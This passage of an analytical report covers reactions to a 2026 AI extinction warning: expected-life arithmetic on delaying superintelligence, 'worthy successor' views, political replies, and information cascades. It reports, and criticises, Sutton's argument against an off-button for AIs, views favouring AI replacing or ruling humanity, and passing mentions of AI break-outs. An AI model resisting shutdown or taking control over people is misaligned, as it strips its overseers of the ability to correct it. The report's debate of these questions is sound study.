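or when *x* is below about 97%. This is a break-even point, not a risk that Bostrom recommends taking. It also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%, which is still well above Wood's one in ten.

People could also wait for AI to become safer. The ten-year delay in the earlier discussion of trust cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, while about 600 million of the world's 8 billion people died of other causes. The other 92.5% would get ten years plus a 95% chance of 1,400 more, so people alive today would live about 1,240 more years on average (0.925 × (10 + 0.95 × 1,400)).

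| Expected years of life | Launch now, 10% risk | Wait ten years, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person alive today | 1,260 | 1,240 |
| Each possible future person | 1,260 | 1,330 |

If only people alive today count, launching now is slightly better than waiting, by 20 years per person or 160 billion years in total. But each possible future person gains 70 years on average from waiting, because extinction would prevent them from living at all. Counting about 2.3 billion future people would be enough to make waiting better, and humanity could have far more descendants than that.

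Much of the disagreement is about whether people who may never exist should count. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out of this paper, but notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays could be best if they reduced the risk and future people counted. Leaving them out seems callous to anyone who thinks extinction would be worse than 8 billion separate deaths. Yet counting them fully could justify something else uncomfortable, denying cures to everyone alive today for ten years, because if a trillion people might live in the future, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save a billion lives on average.

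In Bostrom's more complicated models, the best choice is usually a delay, often of months or a few years. He suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before using it fully, because researchers will learn most about safety once they can study the real system. Developers in a race would find this advice hard to follow unless their rivals paused as well.

His models may also overstate the harm of a short delay, because they give everyone the same yearly risk of death, about 1 in 40. In a population of 8 billion, that would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, whereas the actual rate of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million. In the example above, this assumption would cut the average for waiting from 1,240 years to about 1,045 and make launching now look far better than it is. The error matters less for long delays, because today's population will die at a higher rate as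 it ages.

An average also hides conflicts between people. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable. He also takes into account that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left. Someone who values the next 40 years much more than the 1,360 after them should accept less risk than the simple model suggests.

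### Welcoming replacement

Everyone in Wood's four groups wants humanity to survive, but a few other people think it doesn't have to, as long as sufficiently worthy digital minds come after us.

One of them is the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who organised a symposium called "Worthy Successor" in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. A report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society says he wants advanced AI to be a mind so powerful and wise that we would gladly let it, and not humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". He told the reporter that the event was not about AGI "that eternally serves as a tool for humanity". Shapiro (2026) writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella thinks we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

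Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Alberta, compares AIs to children. In an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the writer asked if he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton began his answer, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA."

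These views share the idea that a mind's value doesn't depend on its species. If an AI could think, create and enjoy life better than we can, a future full of such AIs might be better than a human one. Many people could accept this and still object to replacing humans, because the value of new minds doesn't give anyone permission to get rid of existing ones. Sutton's comparison with parents and children shows the problem, since a mother may give up her own life for her child but not her neighbours' lives.

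A supporter could reply that every generation is replaced without its consent, but our grandchildren outlive us without killing us. The objection about consent would be much weaker if people freely chose, over centuries, to have fewer children and leave the world to AIs, though most extinction warnings describe a very different future.

The AIs that succeed humanity might also not experience anything. Scott Alexander points out in *Should The Future Be Human?* that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them. He also worries that many copies of a model working together might resemble a hive mind more than a nation of individuals, and that not every goal would lead an AI to make art. If the successors felt nothing, they might fill the galaxy with technology that nobody enjoyed. Faggella could say that such minds wouldn't be worthy successors,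 but then someone would have to establish before humanity stepped aside that the AIs had experiences, because a mistake couldn't be corrected afterwards.

Several milder views are easy to confuse with this one. *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) argues that humans have absolute value and that we should prevent their extinction, but that a successor might preserve some of that value if extinction were coming anyway. Others want humans to become digital. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) counts many of them as favouring extinction too because, it argues, digital posthumans would have no reason to keep ordinary humans around. But that is a prediction, and people who hope ordinary and digital humans can live together don't want either to die out.

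It is hard to tell whether Musk would welcome AI replacing humanity. In 2014 he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software.) On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) reports that many people took this as support for replacing humanity, including Marcus, who found it terrifying. But the comparison doesn't have to mean that, because a boot loader can remain on the computer after it has run. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) also notes that Musk still had concerns about safety.

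Handing control to AI is different from welcoming extinction, since humans would go on living under its rule. But they would lose control permanently, which people who warn of extinction consider a disaster. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a dispute over the idea among AI leaders on 25 November. Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts the denial and repeats Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. That figure is one writer's guess, and it doesn't measure how many would welcome extinction.

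The number who would welcome extinction appears much smaller. Shapiro, who used to believe in replacement, calls its supporters a "growing, but still small, chorus". The computer scientist Jaron Lanier also thinks there are few of them, but warns in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* that they are "positioned in stations of great influence". The same article names Google's co-founder Larry Page as a possible example. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, Page said at a party in 2015 that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, which is not quite the same as wanting humans to go extinct.

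## How the reactions shape the debate

Nearly everyone with a view on AI joined the argument that followed Coxon's resignation in September 2026, except people who would welcome human extinction, who took almost no part. Within a week, senators had demanded new laws, a Pentagon official had told an audience not to get carried away, and critics had searched Coxon's past for a motive.

### The first replies

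Coxon posted on Tuesday 8 September, and American politicians were responding by the next day. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said the AI companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first", according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI "kill switch". Common Dreams quotes Senator Bernie Sanders promising a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

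Some of these apparent replies were older than the post. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, announced the bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on the day of the resignation, but an article on PoliticsHome had already announced it by late July. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported on 7 September that ControlAI had drafted it. Sobel's bill would create new crimes punishable by fines or prison and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. It will probably fail because, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains, bills without government support very rarely become law.

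The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament on the Wednesday that AI posed "risks to our national security" but might also help to keep people safe. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* shows that he was answering a question about a report that Anthropic had withheld its newest model from Britain's AI Security Institute. Several outlets presented his answer as a response to the warnings, but he neither accepted nor rejected the claim about extinction.

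Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, asked for a treaty on superintelligence without deciding whether the warnings were true. He wrote that the debate ranged from the end of humanity to "marketing hype" and that governments should step in "either way". His request still counts as advocacy, which depends on what people do rather than how worried they are. The government replied that Britain had the best-funded AI security institute in the world, inviting the public to trust an existing institution.

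Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, is harder to classify. He called the risk "scary as hell", according to Lichtenberg, and said that AI needed guardrails. Yet Government Technology reported that he had once dismissed an AI bill as the product of far-fetched warnings from "wealthy and well-connected AI entrepreneurs", and in 2025 he tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Hugging Face attack may have changed his mind, or he may have noticed that his voters were frightened. His next actions will be better evidence. He chairs the Senate committee that handles about 37% of the chamber's AI bills, according to Lawfare, which describes his priority as deregulation. If he calls the danger frightening and then lets every serious bill die in his committee, he will look like Cohen's underground passenger, who understands what is happening and leaves it to someone else, though he could also have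 good objections to particular bills.

Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, gave the best-known dismissal. In Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), he said it is easy to get caught in a "doom loop" of predictions that AI will put 40% of Americans out of work or destroy humanity. He thought the free market, industry cooperation and contact with the government could reduce the harms.

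Most of Michael's answer fits trust in institutions better than denial, although headlines called it a rejection of the warning. He explained why people were afraid and named the institutions he relied on. He didn't argue that AI couldn't escape control, and he mentioned job losses and extinction in the same sentence without saying which he doubted. He also had an interest in the matter, since he leads the Pentagon's effort to adopt AI faster and helped run its failed negotiations with Anthropic over safeguards on military use. That interest isn't enough to show denial, because people with an interest can also have reasons for their views. His answer is weak where it relies on the free market, since Coxon's complaint was that competition was causing the danger.

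### Attacks on Coxon

ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* points out that because Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares, critics could not easily accuse him of wanting to get rich. Many of them looked instead at his friends and funders.

*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that Musk called the affair a "psy op (for lack of a better term)" that someone had been preparing for a long time. He was replying to Parker Thayer, a researcher who saw Coxon's thread as the start of a well-funded campaign to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Like The Daily Wire, Thayer looked at who funded the accounts that first shared the post. He named Tallinn and another Anthropic investor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Thayer also found it suspicious that Coxon had spoken just as politicians were preparing the most radical AI bill yet.

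The timing of the resignation is weak evidence of a plot, because a resignation in almost any week that autumn would have seemed well timed to someone looking for a connection. Between 3 and 8 September, Sanders announced his bill, ControlAI published Sobel's, and the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the British AI minister about the Hugging Face attack (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

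In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Goertzel argues that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who joined the industry to change it, rather than a programmer who became alarmed by his work. He links Coxon to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. His evidence includes a 2021 fellowship at a London college for people interested in technology and politics, and a 2022 scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation, though he admits that the exact sum is "online gossip". He also accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt.

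If Goertzel has the history right, Coxon feared AI before he worked on it. His fear is then weaker evidence about what goes on inside AI companies, because it may not come from anything he learned there. But this doesn't affect what Coxon reported about his colleagues' beliefs, which several of them confirmed. It would also be odd to ignore everyone who feared AI before working on it, since people who worry about a danger often choose jobs that address it.

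Later accusations were about how the warnings were organised. In *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, a post on the forum Free Republic, SmokingJoe (2026) repeats a claim by the publication Pirate Wires that a public-relations firm was booking Coxon's interviews. Pirate Wires relied on unnamed sources, and Coxon had said that he was not working with any outside organisation. The claim would damage his reputation for honesty if true, but it remains unconfirmed. In late October, Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown, using a network of political committees, charities and research groups. Most political causes, including the campaign against strict AI regulation, have such networks, and having one doesn't make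 a cause wrong.

Whether these attacks count as denial depends on what readers conclude from them. Readers can reasonably trust Coxon's word a little less, but those who conclude that AI is safe because of who paid for a scholarship are rejecting the warning for a reason that has nothing to do with AI.

Other critics kept to the substance. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objected mostly to how Coxon made his case, faulting him for giving so few details, but praised him for giving up his shares and for making it easier for other researchers to speak.

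### Why this warning spread so far

By the end of the week the post had more than 150 million views. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days, according to Lichtenberg. Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, was much more famous than any of them, but his warning did not produce a comparable political response.

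Reports that Coxon "reached" more than 100 million people probably overstated his audience, because one person can add three views by scrolling past a post three times without reading it. But the other view counts have the same problem, and Coxon's post, with about 25 times as many views as Leike's, clearly spread much further.

#### Opposition to data centres

Lichtenberg's first explanation is that the public had already turned against the industry for other reasons. When Hinton resigned, ChatGPT was a few months old and data centres were not a political issue. Lichtenberg says three separate opinion trackers found that opposition to data centres became the majority view in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. In two other polls, at least 71% opposed having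 a data centre nearby, which made data centres less popular than nuclear plants. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had welcomed the industry and then moved to pause or restrict it.

Michael gave nearly the same explanation, but meant it as a criticism, when he spoke of "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet". People who already thought AI companies were raising their bills without asking were presumably more willing to believe the companies were also risking their lives.

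This explains fairly well why the politicians reacted so quickly. They had spent months hearing from angry constituents, and Coxon gave them something to say. It explains less well why his post did so much better than the others. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, yet he drew far fewer views than Leike had nearly two years earlier, when hardly anyone was protesting against data centres. Leike was better known, which may account for the difference, but that would mean the speaker matters as well as the public mood.

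The posts also differed in content, although Lichtenberg calls Leike's "nearly identical" to Coxon's. In the line Lichtenberg quotes, Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril". Coxon's statement that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by 2030 is easier to understand than either, and more frightening. Coxon also had an exclusive story in The Wall Street Journal on the same day and colleagues who publicly agreed with him, and his post followed a summer of AI break-outs.

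#### Cascades

Lichtenberg's other explanation is an *availability cascade*, an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, so a claim seems more plausible when many people repeat it, which leads more people to repeat it. The claim can gain believers even without new evidence.

An *information cascade* is a related process in which people copy each other for sensible reasons. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be true or false. Each person who studies it has a 70% chance of judging it correctly, and people announce their verdicts one at a time.

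1. Ann studies the warning and says it is true.
2. Ben does the same and also says it is true.
3. Carla's own study suggests that it is false. But she has heard two verdicts for it and has only one against, so the evidence still favours the warning, and she says it is true.
4. Dev knows that Carla would have said "true" whatever she found, so her verdict tells him nothing new. He is in the same position as she was and also says it is true, as does everyone after him.

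If the warning is true, the chance that Ann and Ben both judge it true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If it is false, the chance that they both judge it true is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. So the odds that the warning is true are 49 to 9, a probability of about 84%. The odds stay the same whether ten people or ten million join in, because only Ann and Ben revealed what they had found. If ten people had independently judged the warning true, the odds would be nearly 4,800 to 1.

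A cascade can therefore spread false reassurance as easily as a warning, whether the warning is true or false. If Ann and Ben had both said the warning was false, everyone after them might have ignored a real danger. Crowds are wise mainly when their members judge separately, which is a reason to doubt Lichtenberg's claim that the "wisdom of crowds is speaking loudly" about AI. The 150 million views are no evidence that Coxon was right. The agreement of Hubinger and Marks is slightly better evidence, because they had worked on the problem themselves, though people in the same office can start a cascade too.

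Unlike Carla and Dev, real readers can look at arguments as well as verdicts. Many also refused to follow the crowd, including the quarter of Americans who told Politico's pollsters that the warnings were marketing.

The two explanations are compatible, as Lichtenberg says, because an audience that already distrusts AI companies makes a cascade easier to start. But they predict different things. If data centres were the main cause, most of the people who shared the post should already have opposed them. In a cascade, early luck matters more, and a similar post might have failed if fewer well-followed accounts had shared it in the first few minutes. Thayer's claim about early sharing, if correct, fits the cascade explanation. Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to set off cascades on purpose "availability entrepreneurs". Such people can promote true claims as well as false ones.

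### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics often complain that talk of extinction draws limited attention away from harms AI is already causing. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, report the critics' view that research and regulation should focus more on problems such as the power of large technology companies and the use of AI in policing vulnerable groups. They share much of this view and want attention to move from the worst imaginable outcomes to how AI works in society now. But they examined the assumptions in those papers and didn't measure whether the warnings took attention from anything else.

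Biddle (2026) illustrates the complaint in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, arguing that the technology world was too busy imagining doomsdays to notice a real one that nearly happened between nuclear powers. If AI did bring two such countries close to war, the story deserved a great deal of attention. But the press might have neglected it even if Coxon had never posted, so the example can't show that one fear crowded out the other.

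The argument that extinction warnings distract from AI's present harms depends on several causal steps, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* questions each of them. Critics say, for instance, that the warnings increase hype and investment in AI, which then draw attention away from those harms. Swoboda and colleagues answer that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, because it could have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the warnings did bring in money, it wouldn't follow that people cared less about biased software.

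The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one version of the claim directly in three online experiments, published in April 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then asked participants how concerned they were about various dangers.

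People who read about catastrophe did not become less concerned about present harms, which suggests that worrying about one does not reduce worry about the other. Participants were also much more worried about present harms than about extinction to begin with.

However, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments can't show how institutions choose their priorities, spend research money or decide what to regulate. Unlike worry, a politician's time is fixed. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that Sanders arranged for Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra to brief senators for an hour on 16 September. The senators could not also spend that hour on deepfakes. The experiments also tested a few headlines, not months of constant coverage.

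Researchers could test the institutional version by counting hearings, grants and laws on present harms before and after a burst of extinction warnings. The available signs are mixed. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes "a big wave of state policy" on immediate harms, such as chatbots that worsen mental health crises, that came more than two years after the first famous warnings. But the wave might have been bigger without the warnings.

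### Do labels harden positions?

In the weeks after the resignation, people on all sides used labels freely. Gizmodo jokingly called Coxon a "doomlord" in its headline, *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. Goertzel wrote that Coxon was technically good enough for him to hire, "well if he wasn't a doomer".

Labels such as "doomer" and "denier" hide important differences. "Doomer" can refer to Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction above 10%, or to Yudkowsky, who thinks it nearly certain. "Denier" blurs the difference between denial and reasoned disagreement. People who disagree about the odds can still want the same policies, but they are less likely to find that out if they have been told that the other side is a cult or is paid by the industry.

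*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) anticipated this, warning that the quality of debate could fall if safety became politicised, and that people might not take the subject seriously enough if it reminded them of science fiction. These were predictions about how people would behave, not measurements. The claim that labels harden positions is plausible, but so far this report supports it only with examples and assertion.

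Cruz is a counterexample. He had publicly sided with those who thought the warnings far-fetched and self-interested, which should have made changing his mind embarrassing, yet he called the danger frightening within two days of Coxon's post. Schmidt also went from mocking the idea to warning about it. A better test would be to show people the same argument from a "doomer", a "sceptic" or an unlabelled researcher, and measure whether the label changed how willing they were to reconsider.

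### Do missed dates cost warners credibility?

If humanity survives 2030, many people will count that against Coxon, although he said only that people in the industry believed AI *could* kill everyone by then.

When a predicted date for extinction passes, someone who gave a confident warning should lose much more credibility than someone who gave a cautious one. Suppose a listener begins by thinking it equally likely that a warner or a sceptic understands AI better, and the sceptic puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 1%. If the warner says 50% and humanity survives, the listener should now give the warner only about a 34% chance of having the better understanding (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.99)). If the warner says 10%, the figure falls only to about 48%.

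Research on other hazards suggests that false alarms can make people less likely to heed later warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms, presumably because fewer people took shelter. But tornado warnings are frequent, and people learn within the hour whether they were right. An extinction warning can cover decades, and nobody would be alive to confirm a correct one. The predicted extinction might also be averted because governments heeded the warning and removed the danger.

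The history of AI warnings doesn't yet show clearly whether earlier warnings weaken the response to later ones. The best-known warnings from 2023 gave no date. The political response to Coxon was much larger than the response to any of them, so they had not exhausted the public's patience, but nobody can say how much larger it would have been if people hadn't heard similar warnings before.

People who warn of extinction can protect their credibility by also making shorter-term predictions, as Amodei did with the botnet and Cotra did with the hidden operation inside an AI company. Both predicted what AI will be able to do by 2027, and evaluators can test for those abilities without waiting for a disaster. If AI falls well short, people should trust the longer-term forecasts less.

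### Has the issue split by party?

Lichtenberg called the response to Coxon bipartisan in a way that responses to the earlier episodes had not been. Besides Cruz, the Republican senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI to demand details of the Hugging Face attack, Rozen reported for Reuters.

But Ough notes that most of the dozens of members of Congress who called for action were Democrats. They included Murphy, whom Rozen lists among possible presidential candidates for 2028. A week after the resignation, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and testing. Hawley had asked for information, which commits a politician to much less. Republicans had some reason to avoid endorsing the warnings, since Trump was dismissing them and Thayer was telling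 conservatives that the warnings were a campaign for the Democrats.

Still, the parties had not divided over AI the way they have over climate change. Republican voters were less worried than Democrats in the autumn's polls, but most of them saw at least a moderate risk, and one of the three serious proposals in Congress had a Republican backer. That could change quickly if Trump or a Democratic candidate made AI a test of loyalty.

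The issue has also brought together people with different complaints. Transformer found conservatives who worried about both chatbots that harm children and existential threats. On the left, Sanders's office published *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* in March, months before Coxon's post. In it, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez argued for a halt to data centres to "ensure the safety of humanity" and attacked the billionaires building them. With his September bill, Sanders likewise promised to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans could not control.

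The size of a coalition like this helps it pass laws, but its members want different things. A family that opposes a data centre because of their electricity bill may be satisfied if the company builds its own power station, but that will not satisfy someone who fears superintelligence, because the company could still train the same model there. Sanders's emphasis on billionaires may attract voters who have never thought about alignment, but it may also put off Republicans who have thought about it.
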